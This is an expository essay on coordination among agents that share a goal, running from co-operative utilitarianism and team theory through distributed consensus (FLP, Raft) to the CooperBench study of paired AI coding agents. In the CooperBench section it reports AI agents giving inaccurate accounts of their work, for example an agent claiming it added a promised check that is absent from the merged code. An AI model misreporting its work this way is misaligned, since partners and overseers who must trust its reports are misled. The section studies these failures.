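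A theory can guarantee 10 when both agents follow it only if it covers how they decide as well as what they do. Two selfish people who leave their buttons alone each do what a co-operator would do with an unwilling partner, but neither has looked for a willing one. In *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one contributor takes Regan's central lesson to be that agents need to follow the theory and not merely behave as it requires.

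Under both team reasoning and Regan's theory, no one has the right to decide for the others. Whiff and Poof each work out the plan for themselves and arrive at the same answer, so neither has to accept a decision he would not have made. They need a shared method of deciding as well as a shared goal, but such a method is not an authority even in the broad sense.

### How an agent can know that the others use the same method

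Whiff should count Poof as a co-operator only if Poof will count him as one, and Poof should apply the same test to Whiff. Regan knew that this looks circular and spent much of his book showing that the procedure can avoid the circularity.

A simple version of the procedure fails even if both agents are willing. Suppose Whiff correctly identifies Poof as willing, but Poof then miscalculates and decides that the best plan is for Whiff alone to push. Whiff pushes, Poof doesn't, and they get 0. Regan therefore adds a step in which each agent checks the others for mistakes, drops anyone who has made one, and plans again with the rest.

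Agents who carry out the full procedure correctly are guaranteed to achieve the best result they can as a group, but carrying it out correctly includes having true beliefs about the others. Regan doesn't say how an agent is to get these beliefs, which might come from past experience, direct observation or a lucky guess. In practice, he expects people to use a simpler procedure, such as estimating how many others will co-operate rather than examining each one.

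Bacharach accounted for this uncertainty by letting a team reasoner consider the chance that some members will not reason as a team. Suppose Whiff and Poof each reason as a team with probability w and otherwise leave their buttons alone out of habit. If team reasoners push, the average result is 10w² + 6(1−w)². If they don't, the result is always 6. Pushing is better only if w is above 75%. It gives an average of about 8.2 when w is 90%, but only about 5.4 when w is 70%. Even a perfect team reasoner should therefore settle for the worse equilibrium if the others are not likely enough to reason as a team.

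Regan admits that the procedure itself can have bad effects. He imagines a mad telepath who will blow up Macy's department store if he catches Whiff using it. Any theory that requires people to think in a certain way is open to this kind of objection, and a theory about acts alone has the flaw he proved earlier, so he concludes that no theory can be perfect. The ordinary drawbacks are the time and effort of working out what others will do, which he expects to be small compared with the benefits of coordinating.

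### Two plans that are equally good

The third step of team reasoning requires one combination to be better than all the others. In the two-job case, two combinations are equally good, so when the agents ask "what should we do?", they can conclude that one of them should take each job, but not which agent should take which job.

Regan's proof also begins by assuming a single best plan, although he says he can adapt the procedure to cases with several. Requiring everyone to settle on the same plan doesn't, on its own, tell them which one to choose.

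In another of Regan's examples, the result is worth 3 if both agents push, 4 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. For the best result, exactly one agent must push, but nothing distinguishes the two. J. J. C. Smart suggested that in such cases each agent should use the random strategy that would be best if everyone used it. If each pushes with probability p, the average result is 3p² + 8p(1−p), which is highest at p = 0.8, where it equals 3.2. This is slightly better than both pushing for certain, but still well short of 4.

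To get 4 reliably, the agents need something to break the tie, such as a convention. Team reasoning then gives them a reason to follow it, because following it is a better plan than choosing at random.

### Learning agents and the climbing game

In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier showed that agents that learn by trial and error can get stuck in a similar way to Whiff and Poof. Without a special way of reasoning, these agents may not discover which combination of actions has the highest payoff. In Claus and Boutilier's "climbing game", each of two agents repeatedly chooses one of three actions, here called X, Y and Z, and both receive the same payoff.

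| | B plays X | B plays Y | B plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays Y** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **A plays Z** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose both agents begin by choosing at random. A then averages about −6.3 from X, −7.7 from Y and 3.7 from Z, while B averages about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both therefore choose Z, for a shared payoff of 5. B then finds that switching to Y while A plays Z raises the payoff to 6, and A finds that switching to Y as well raises it to 7. Now neither can improve the payoff alone, and if one tries X while the other stays on Y, it falls to −30. They can reach 11 only if both switch to X at about the same time.

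Claus and Boutilier compared two kinds of learner. Independent learners track only how much reward each of their own actions has brought. Joint-action learners also observe the other agent's actions, so they can discover that the pair gets 11 when both play X. But like Whiff, a joint-action learner can know which combination is best and still have good reason not to do its part, because it judges its options by how often its partner has played each action. If B plays either X or Y, A does best to play X only if the probability that B plays X is above about 77%.

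Later researchers found several ways to reach the reward of 11. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed in 2000 that each agent should judge an action by the best result it has ever produced, and so ignore losses that may be due to the partner's experiments. Both agents then rate X at 11 and choose it. Each agent also keeps its current choice until it finds a better one. Because both agents see the same rewards, if several combinations tie for best, they stay with the first of these they find.

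This optimism can mislead agents when rewards depend on luck. Suppose that when both agents play Y, the reward is either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic agent remembers the 14 and prefers Y to X. Other researchers developed agents that give bad results less weight without ignoring them entirely. These agents handle luck better, but how much weight they should give bad results depends on the task.

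Designers can also train the agents together, using a program with access to all their actions, and let them act separately afterwards. For a table with nine cells, the program can look for the highest number. But ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion possible combinations, so larger systems need shortcuts. QMIX, a widely used method that Tabish Rashid and colleagues published in 2018, assumes that whatever raises an individual agent's score never lowers the team's. This assumption fails in the climbing game, where X can be the best action or a disastrous one, depending on what the partner does. Later versions of QMIX relaxed the assumption and could solve small games of this kind, but they still rely on approximations in large ones.

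Agents that can repeat the game, unlike Whiff and Poof, can also coordinate by learning. If A keeps playing X, B will eventually find that X scores 11 while its other actions score 0 or less. B learns this without orders from A, but the pair may lose 30 several times first. This method fails if both agents are equally stubborn and insist on taking job 1. The designers can prevent this by giving both agents the same rule for when to persist and when to yield, so that neither has to direct the other.

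## Coordination when each agent knows something different

Whiff and Poof each knew everything about their situation except what the other would do. Members of a team usually also know different things about the world. Even if they agree on the goal and reason perfectly, they can do badly because the person who has to decide lacks a fact that only a colleague knows.

### Teams with one payoff and separate observations

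The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory, in which a team is a group whose members all receive the same payoff but observe different things and make different decisions. Each member follows a rule that assigns an action to everything they might observe. A plan is a set of rules, one for each member, and the best plan is the one with the highest average payoff. Radner published the paper "Team Decision Problems" in 1962, and he and Marschak published the book *Economic Theory of Teams* in 1972.

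A team also has to decide who should find out what and who should tell whom. Radner, in *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems*, describes the theory's central problem as choosing both the members' information and their rules for acting on it. A message is worth sending if it raises the average payoff by more than the cost of sending it.

A plan is "person-by-person optimal" if no member could raise the team's average payoff by changing only his own rule. Whiff and Poof's plan of leaving both buttons alone meets this test, although pushing both would have been better. A common way to look for a good plan is to start with a guess and improve one member's rule at a time until no single change helps. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) point out in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* that this search leads to a person-by-person optimal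 plan, which is not always the team's best.

Radner identified a class of problems in which a plan that no member can improve alone is always the best one. The members choose quantities, such as how much to produce, and a graph of the cost of their choices forms a smooth bowl with one lowest point. Suppose A can move only north or south in the bowl and B only east or west. If neither can go lower alone, they are at the bottom. If the graph has two hollows, as in Whiff and Poof's case, they may get stuck in the shallower one. Even with a single hollow, they can get stuck partway down if a sharp crease runs diagonally through it, because they can follow the crease down only by both moving at once.

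Some of these problems have simple solutions. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Radner showed that if the uncertain quantities follow bell curves and the team's objective is quadratic, the team can do no better than linear rules, in which each member multiplies their observations by fixed numbers and adds up the results. But John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that solves every case.

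### A game with one missing bit

A small game shows how much a single message can help. Agents A and B each see the result of a private coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. A's bit is a, and B's bit is b. Each agent then outputs 0 or 1 without communicating. They win or lose together, according to this table.

| a | b | To win, their outputs must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | the same |
| 0 | 1 | the same |
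| 1 | 0 | the same |
| 1 | 1 | different |

The agents can agree on any plan before the game. To win in all four cases, their plan would have to meet four conditions:

1. A's output for 0 is the same as B's output for 0.
2. A's output for 0 is the same as B's output for 1.
3. A's output for 1 is the same as B's output for 0.
4. A's output for 1 is different from B's output for 1.

Conditions 1 and 2 mean that B gives the same output whatever he sees, and that A gives this output for 0. Condition 3 means that A gives it for 1 as well. But then A and B also give the same output when both bits are 1, which contradicts condition 4. Every plan therefore fails in at least one of the four cases. Each case has a probability of 25%, so no plan can win more than 75% of the time. The agents can reach 75% by always outputting 0, since they then lose only when both bits are 1.

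Extra coin tosses don't help, even if both agents can see them, because a randomised plan only chooses between fixed plans, and no fixed plan wins more than 75% of the time. Physicists study this puzzle, which they call the CHSH game, because agents who measured entangled particles could win about 85% of the time.

Now suppose A can send B one bit, the value of a. A always outputs 0, and B outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, so they win every time. If a win is worth 4, the message raises their average payoff from 3 to 4 and is worth sending if it costs less than 1. If messages always arrive, A can save money by sending one only when a is 1, because B can then take silence to mean 0. A then sends a message half the time, so this is worthwhile if each message costs less than 2.

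The agents failed to win every game because they lacked information. Team reasoning would lead them to a plan that wins 75% of the time, which is the most any plan can achieve. Each of the 16 possible plans wins in either three cases or one, and either agent can turn a plan that wins in one case into a plan that wins in three by reversing his own outputs. Every person-by-person optimal plan in this game is therefore also the team's best, so the agents were not stuck in an inferior plan.

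A director who receives no reports would do no better. He could tell both agents to output 0, or give them conditional orders such as "copy the bit you see", but any such orders amount to a plan. A director who hears from A can make the team win every time by telling B to output 0 if a is 0 and to copy b if a is 1. This takes a report and an order, whereas A and B could get the same result with one direct message.

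The agents still have to agree on a plan. Always outputting 0 works just as well as always outputting 1, provided both agents do the same. But if A follows one plan and B follows the other, their outputs always differ and they win only 25% of the time.

### Hayek's case against central direction

Agents can easily report a fact that fits into one bit, but the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that most of the knowledge an economy depends on is much harder to report. He saw the dispute about economic planning as a dispute about whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should plan separately. In his view, the better system is the one that makes fuller use of what people know.

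Hayek accepts that a body of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge. But people also know about "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a half-empty ship or a colleague's unused skill. These circumstances change from day to day, and a report may arrive too late to be useful. Compiling statistics for a central office also requires lumping together items whose differences in location or quality may matter for a decision. Hayek concludes that decisions must be left to the "man on the spot".

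A person making a local decision doesn't know how it affects everyone else. Hayek thinks prices can give people the information they need. If a source of tin disappears, tin users need to know only that tin has become more valuable elsewhere. Suppose five workshops each need a tonne of tin, for jobs worth 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and only three tonnes are left. At a price of 5 per tonne, the two workshops with the least valuable jobs stop buying, and the other three get the tin. None of them needs to know why tin is scarce or what the other workshops make.

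People in a market don't share an objective, and they save tin because they would have to pay for it. Members of a team could use prices as messages without paying them, by agreeing to use tin only for jobs worth more to the team than a posted number. But someone, or some rule, would have to keep adjusting the number until demand matched supply. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, used team theory to compare messages about prices with messages about demand. They note that economists usually assume such adjustments finish before anyone has to decide, which may not be true in practice.

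Hayek's argument is strongest for decisions that depend on local and changing facts, and weaker for those that depend on how the needs of different places compare. A group can also combine central and local decisions. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) analyses an arrangement in which a resource manager with full information divides the resources among many processes, and the manager of each process then makes a further decision using only local information. Yves Simon's high command similarly orders an officer to hold a position but leaves him to decide how. Much of Hayek's criticism does not apply to central direction of this kind, if the centre can get the information it needs to divide the resources.

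### Why the best plan can be hard to compute

Even a planner who knows exactly what each agent might see and do may be unable to work out the best plan. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved this for tasks in which several agents repeatedly observe and act, and all receive the same reward. Its examples include robots playing football and computers controlling a power grid.

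They compared the difficulty of planning for such teams with that of planning for one agent. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how quickly the time or memory needed grows as problems get larger. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n², while exponential time grows like 2ⁿ. For a problem of size 50, n² is 2,500 steps and 2ⁿ is more than a quadrillion. The table shows the difficulty of the hardest cases, for tasks with fewer steps than the world has possible states.

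| Who acts | What they observe | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The whole situation | Polynomial time is enough. |
| One agent | Part of the situation | Polynomial memory is enough, but polynomial time probably isn't. |
| Two or more agents | Each may observe a different part | Polynomial time is definitely not enough, and exponential time probably isn't either. |

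Planning for a team is harder because the number of possible plans grows so quickly. Suppose each of two agents sees one of two signals at every step and then chooses one of two actions. Over three steps, an agent may have to act after any of 14 different sequences of signals, so it has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible rules for choosing its actions. Together, the two agents have about 268 million possible plans over three steps and about 2 × 10³⁷ over five.

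A single agent also has many possible rules, but a planner can find the best action for each sequence of signals separately, working backwards from the last step. With two agents, A's best action after one sequence depends on what B would do after every sequence B might have seen, so the planner can't choose A's actions one at a time.

Bernstein and colleagues proved their result by turning a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle asks whether a large square grid can be filled with tiles under rules about which types may be adjacent. In the task, A and B each learn the location of one random square and have to name a tile for it. They lose if their squares are adjacent and the tiles break the rules, or if they have the same square and name different tiles. Since neither knows which square the other has, they can be sure of not losing only if they have agreed on a correct tiling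 of the whole grid. Police use the same method when they question two suspects separately to check their story. A grid with a million squares along each side has a trillion squares, but its size can be written in about 20 bits.

This result concerns the hardest cases. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier classes of problem, such as those in which one agent's actions don't affect what happens to the other or what the other sees. It gives polynomial-time methods for some tasks in which the agents aim to reach a particular goal. Designers can also settle for a plan that is good but not the best.

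A director who writes everyone's instructions in advance has to solve the same problem as the agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty of planning for a team to the lack of a "common belief state", a single estimate of the situation that all the agents hold. If the agents share everything they see, the problem becomes no harder than planning for one agent that sees part of the situation. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. Both findings can be true because agents that can send messages, but don't automatically share everything, also have to work out what to send and when.

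### A coordinator that need not exist

Agents that share only some of their information can use the shared part to direct themselves. Nayyar and colleagues describe a method in which every agent works out what an imaginary coordinator would order.

1. Each agent collects the information that all the agents have in common.
2. It calculates the best instructions that a coordinator with only this information could give. These instructions tell every agent what to do for each thing it might have seen privately.
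3. It finds its own instruction and applies it to what it has in fact seen.

In the game with two bits, the agents at first have no information in common about the coin tosses, so the best coordinator wins only 75% of the time. After A sends a to B, both agents know a. If a is 0, the coordinator would tell both to output 0. If a is 1, it would tell A to output 0 and B to copy b. A real director would give the same orders after hearing from A, but each agent can now work them out alone.

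The method can also reduce the number of plans to compare. In Nayyar and colleagues' smallest example, two agents see one shared bit, and each also sees a private bit. Each agent needs an output for each of the four combinations of bits it might see, so it has 16 possible rules, and the pair has 256 possible plans. The imaginary coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, an agent has four possible instructions, so there are 16 pairs to compare, or 32 in total.

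Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator's best instructions are also the best plan for the team. They extend the method to tasks with many steps, in which agents add some of their observations and actions to a shared memory under a fixed protocol. The team's problem then becomes a problem for one agent that sees only part of the situation. It can still be very hard to solve, because the coordinator chooses a full set of conditional instructions each time rather than a single action.

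Like team reasoners, agents who use this method each work out the group's plan and then do their part in it. Nobody gives orders, but the agents must have the same beliefs about how the world works, calculate the same way and break ties by the same rule. The two commanders in the siege could not use this method, because A's imaginary coordinator would send both of them to the wall and B's would send both to the river. Software agents can meet these conditions more easily if a designer gives them all the same program.

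The agents must also know which information they share. If A wrongly thinks that B has received a message, they will imagine coordinators with different information.

### Messages that may not arrive

Everyone in a group can know something without its being common knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, illustrate the difference with a puzzle about children who can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy, and their father announces that at least one of them is. Both already knew this, because each could see the other. But before the announcement, Alice didn't know that Bob knew, because she thought her own forehead might be clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud.

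The father asks whether anyone can prove that he or she is muddy, and all the children say no. Alice reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded that he was muddy and said yes, so she must be muddy too. Bob reasons in the same way, and both say yes when the father asks again. If the father had told each child privately that at least one of them was muddy, without the others noticing, Alice could not have drawn this conclusion.

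Agents who communicate by messenger cannot make such a public announcement. The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised their difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem proved unsolvable in distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages.

Two generals, A and B, are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, he will lose. They have made no plans, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it has arrived, so he won't attack until B confirms it. B sends a confirmation, but he doesn't know whether it has arrived, so he needs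 A to confirm it.

No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose some plan worked, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived. Since the generals never attack separately, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a plan with one fewer message would also have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this plan needed the fewest. The generals can't attack without any messages either, because B would not know that A wanted to.

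Halpern and Moses prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, their attack must be common knowledge. Each delivered message adds only one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows A's intention, and after the second, A knows that B knows. More generally, if messages may fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them.

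Giving A authority over B would make no difference, because an order has to reach B just as a suggestion does, and A would still need to know that it had arrived. A plan made before the generals separated would solve the problem. Halpern and Moses note that if everyone has access to the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Generals who had already agreed to attack at five could therefore do so without sending any messages.

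The generals also fail because they insist on certainty, even when a small risk would be worth taking. Suppose victory is worth 10 to each general, defeat −100, and not attacking 0. Each messenger has an independent 10% chance of capture. A could send two messengers and attack regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. There is a 1% chance that both are captured, so the average result is 8.9. With only one messenger, the average would be −1, and they would do better to stay in camp. If A waited for a confirmation before attacking, he would only pass the risk on to B, who would have to attack without knowing whether the confirmation had arrived.

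### Computers that may stop

Computers can have trouble agreeing even if every message arrives. The computers that hold a bank's records, for example, must all either accept a transaction or discard it. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved in 1985 that no protocol can guarantee such agreement under the following conditions:

- Each computer starts with a 0 or a 1, and all that reach a decision must choose the same value. Both values must be possible outcomes, so the computers can't simply always choose 0.
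- Every message eventually arrives, exactly once and without errors, but it may take any length of time.
- The computers may run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks.
- Each computer acts deterministically, so it cannot toss a coin.
- At most one computer may stop working, and the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is only slow.

Any protocol that never lets two computers decide differently can then run forever without a decision. The first of the proof's two parts is that some starting position leaves the outcome open. Suppose three computers must decide 0 if they all start with 0, and 1 if they all start with 1. In the list 000, 001, 011, 111, each starting position differs from the next in one computer's value. If every starting position fixed the outcome, the outcome would have to change from 0 to 1 somewhere along this list, for example between 001 and 011. These differ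 only in the second computer's value. If that computer stops before doing anything, the other two see the same things in both cases, so they must reach the same decision in both. At least one of the two positions therefore leaves the outcome open.

The second part is that unlucky delays can keep the outcome open. Suppose the outcome depended on a single step by one computer. That computer might stop just then, and the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step. Nor can the outcome depend on which of two computers acts first, because each can act without affecting the other. Fischer and colleagues use this to show that some order of events always avoids the decisive step while still delivering every message and giving every working computer its turn.

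The result applies even to computers with identical goals, and appointing a director would not avoid it. If the director goes silent, the others must either wait, perhaps forever, or replace a director that may still be working. But the result rules out only a guarantee, and Fischer and colleagues say it does not show that such problems have no practical solution. They suggest making realistic assumptions about timing, or requiring only that the computers decide with probability 1. They also give a protocol that always works if more than half the computers are running at the start and none stops afterwards.

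### A leader that the others can replace

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a practical protocol that keeps identical lists of commands on several computers so that the system can continue if some of them fail. One computer, the leader, receives all new commands, decides their order and sends them to the others.

1. A regularly sends messages to show that it is still running. Whenever another computer receives one, it restarts a timer set to a random length.
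2. A loses its connection to the others, and C's timer runs out first. C raises the number of the current term from 1 to 2, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
3. Each computer can vote only once in a term, and only for a candidate whose list is at least as up to date as its own. B and D vote for C, which now has three of the five votes and becomes the leader.
4. A's connection returns, and A still acts as the leader under term 1. The others reject its messages because the term is out of date. When A sees the higher number, it becomes a follower.

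The random timers make it unlikely that similar computers will all seek election at once. If all the timers ran out together, every computer would vote for itself and none would win, much as identical robots drive to the same charging bay. If a vote does split, the computers hold another election with new random timers.

Majority voting prevents two leaders from winning the same term, since two candidates can't both get three of five votes. It also protects earlier decisions. A command becomes final once three computers have stored it, and any three voters must include at least one of them. That computer will not vote for a candidate whose list is less up to date than its own, so the new leader's list contains every final command. If a network fault cuts A and B off from the rest, A may keep acting as leader for a while, but it can't make a new command final with only two computers.

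Raft is consistent with Fischer and colleagues' result because it guarantees that any decisions the computers reach will agree, but not that they will always reach one. Votes could in theory split again and again, and long delays could prevent the computers from keeping a leader. They would then stop accepting commands, but their lists would not contradict each other. Raft also assumes that faulty computers stop working and do not send false messages.

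#### Authority or protocol

A Raft leader fits the definition of a director. It decides where to place new commands in its list without consulting the other computers, which copy the list and delete any of their own entries that conflict with it. If two customers ask for the last seat on a flight at the same moment, the leader puts one request before the other, though the protocol doesn't favour either customer.

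But the leader has far less power than Hobbes's sovereign. It cannot punish the other computers, delete entries from its own list or keep its position once a majority has moved on to a new term. Any computer with a sufficiently up-to-date list can replace it. The protocol determines who leads and what a leader may do, so the leader has authority only over questions the protocol leaves open, such as the order of two requests.

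Computers can also agree without a strong leader. An older protocol called Paxos treats them as equals at its core and adds a weak form of leadership for speed. Ongaro and Ousterhout argue that this makes sense for a single decision, but that electing a leader to coordinate a series of decisions is simpler and faster.

Engineers choose the protocol and install the same program on each computer before it joins the group. Halpern and Moses write that one way a group can gain common knowledge is for its processors to have the information from the start, and they compare this to licensed drivers' knowledge of what a red light means. A Raft leader does not need force or a reputation for wisdom, because every computer already runs the rules that make it follow the leader.

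## Promises and protocols between agents that want the same result

Agents that choose their own actions, unlike the computers that run Raft, often have only each other's promises to rely on. Hobbes distrusted promises because the party who performs second can gain by breaking his word. Agents that share an objective don't face this temptation, but their promises can still fail.

### What a promise does when nobody gains by breaking it

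In the two-job case, A's promise to take job 1 serves as a convention for that one occasion, and no one needs to threaten him to make him keep it.

Agent A may still find a reason to break the agreement. Suppose the result is worth 10 if A and B do as agreed, but A then notices that it would be worth 11 if they swapped jobs. If A switches and B hasn't heard, both do job 2 and the result is worth nothing. A should switch only if the chance that B hears in time and swaps too is above 10/11, or about 91%. A partner who reconsiders whenever he spots a small improvement is therefore harder to work with than one who sticks to the plan.

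Promises also fail by accident. A may forget what he promised, misunderstand it, or believe he has finished when he hasn't. A shared goal doesn't prevent these mistakes, and B loses as much by relying on A as he would if A had cheated him.

### Joint intentions and the duty to tell the others

The AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque asked what makes people a team rather than individuals who happen to pursue the same goal. They set out an answer with José Nunes in "On Acting Together" (1990) and developed it in "Teamwork" (1991). In outline, two agents have a joint commitment to a result if three conditions hold:

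1. Neither thinks they have achieved the result yet, and both want to.
2. Each keeps this goal until he comes to believe that they have achieved it, that it is impossible, or that it has become pointless.
3. An agent who comes to believe one of these things takes on a new goal, which is to make sure that the other knows it too.

Each agent must also believe that the other is committed in this way, believe that the other believes the same of him, and so on.

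The third condition matters because an agent normally drops a goal that is finished or hopeless. Suppose A and B are repairing a pump to stop a cellar from flooding. A works on the motor indoors while B lays pipe outside. A finds that the motor has cracked beyond repair and goes home without telling B, who spends the rest of the day laying pipe for a pump that will never run. The same thing could happen if A discovered that the pump already worked, or heard that the flood warning was over. Neither agent was selfish or broke a promise about his own part of the work.

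If the shared objective includes not wasting B's time, A already has a reason to tell B. But if all they share is the wish for a dry cellar, telling B does nothing for that goal, since the cellar will flood anyway. In that case, Cohen and Levesque's duty to tell him gives A a reason that the goal doesn't. The duty also lets B assume that the work is still worth doing as long as A hasn't called, so he needn't keep asking.

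B can rely on A's silence only if A's messages usually arrive. Taken strictly, the duty requires A to create something very close to common knowledge, which the two generals could not achieve because their messengers might be captured. In practice, A would have to settle for B's reply that he has understood.

### SharedPlans and the contract net

Cohen and Levesque were mainly concerned with what holds a team together and when its members may stop. In "Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action" (1996), Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus looked more closely at how members divide a complicated job. The paper extended the SharedPlans model that Grosz had developed with Candace Sidner. In their model, a team can start with a partial plan and fill in the details as it goes, and its members don't have to know how the others will do their parts. But each member must intend to do their own part and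 intend that the others succeed.

This second intention is useful when, for example, two cooks share one large pot and A is making soup while B is making a stew. If A intended only to make soup, he would take the pot. Because he also intends that B's stew turn out well, he asks whether B needs it, even if he does not know how to make a stew.

Reid Smith's "The Contract Net Protocol" (1980) is older and more concrete. It describes how computers can share out tasks by exchanging messages:

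1. **Announcement.** A computer that has a task to hand over becomes the manager of that task. It tells the others what the task is, who may bid, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes.
2. **Bid.** Computers with spare capacity compare the announcements they have received and bid for a task that suits them.
3. **Award.** The manager chooses a bid and gives the task to the winner, which becomes the contractor.
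4. **Report.** The contractor does the work and sends back the result. It can also split the task and announce the parts, in which case it becomes a manager too.

A manager directs only one task, and its role ends with the contract. The same computer can manage one task while working as a contractor on another. Bids let a manager use local knowledge without collecting all of it, since each computer reports only how well it could do the task. Computers that share an objective have no reason to exaggerate in their bids, though self-interested bidders might.

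Awarding tasks one at a time can still produce a bad division of work. Suppose agent A needs two hours for task 1 and three for task 2, while agent B needs three hours for task 1 and ten for task 2. If a manager announces task 1 first, A wins it with the better bid. Only B is then free for task 2, and the two tasks take 12 hours of work in total. They would have taken six if B had done task 1 and A had done task 2.

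### CooperBench

Software developers often work on separate copies of a program and merge their changes later. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this, using 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task consists of two features, which are small additions or fixes to the same program. A feature changes about 52 lines of code on average.

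Two agents each implement one feature in their own copy of the program, which their partner cannot see. Each agent can take up to 100 actions and message its partner at any time. When both finish, the benchmark software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes all of them. The researchers had checked that the features were compatible by writing a joint solution, but in 77% of the tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflicted with each other.

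Pairs of agents running one of the leading models, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that had to write both features. Of the 652 tasks, GPT-5 completed 315 alone and 183 as a pair, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 307 alone and 168 as a pair. The gap was widest for tasks of medium difficulty.

On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected because more pieces have to work. If each agent's piece had an independent 83% chance of working, success would have fallen from 69% to 57% and then 47%. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that each extra agent also made the others' work harder to fit together. But the 46 tasks came from only three sets of related features, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. *CoCoBench* (2026),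 a benchmark of planning tasks for agents with simulated bodies, found a much smaller decline. Averaged over the models it tested, success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four.

#### What the messages achieved

The coding agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. For most of the models, the messages significantly reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes but did not significantly raise the success rate. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 13.9% of tasks without messages and 20.4% with them. Once automatic methods had resolved the remaining conflicts, pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messages, so the messages had mostly prevented problems that software could fix afterwards.

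Agents were good at agreeing on which lines each would edit. Pairs had conflicts 29.4% of the time when an agent sent a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% otherwise, although this is a correlation and better-organised agents may also be more likely to plan early. Agents were worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, both had to add an option to the same function, which sorts items into groups. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. The first agent's option controlled whether the function treated "CA" and "ca" as different, and it should have been off by default. The second agent also added this option to its own copy but reported that it was on by default, and neither agent noticed the contradiction.

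The researchers read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: an agent ignores what its partner has told it | 42% | B says where it will add a list of filters. A carries on as if B's code won't exist. |
| Commitment: an agent doesn't do what it promised | 32% | An agent promises to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reports that it has done so. The merged program doesn't contain the check. |
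| Communication: the agents fail to exchange what they need to know | 26% | A asks which of two approaches B prefers, and B never answers. |

The agent gained nothing by leaving out the check it had promised, so this was not the betrayal that Hobbes feared. Khatua and colleagues emphasise that the partner could not see the agent's copy of the program and had to trust the agent's report. This explains why nobody caught the error before the merge, but not why the agent made it. Such an agent might break just as many promises even if its partner could check them, but the two could then repair the damage in time.

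Successful pairs tended to make more specific promises. For example, they divided a file by exact line numbers, or one agent proposed two complete ways to divide the work and the other chose one. Both agents also confirmed the division before starting, so neither mistook a proposal for an agreement.

#### Whether the agents shared a goal

CooperBench is weaker evidence about agents with a shared objective than its name suggests. The researchers told each agent to implement its own feature and avoid merge conflicts, but never showed it the description of its partner's feature. An agent could follow these instructions without caring whether its partner's feature worked. The agents shared a goal only in that the benchmark scored the merged result. A single agent also saw both descriptions and all the code, so the performance gap between one agent and two reflects missing information as well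 as failures to cooperate.

Later results from the same project make it less likely that the setup alone caused the agents' failures. Khatua and colleagues report in the October 2026 conference version that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could write its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time as a pair. People may have done better partly because they understood, without being told, that the whole program was supposed to work.

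#### Newer models

Newer models score higher, but pairs of equals still do worse than one agent. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks alone and 13 as an ordinary pair, again half as many. On a set of 469 tasks, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents succeeded 59.1% of the time, less often than a single GPT-5.5 agent. A GPT-5.5 team with a leader reached 74.4%.

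The GPT-5.5 pairs also had an optional setting that the original pairs lacked. According to the CooperBench documentation, it lets agents fetch and merge each other's code while they work, so they can look at what a partner claims to have written. The model changed too, so the scores do not isolate how much the setting helped.

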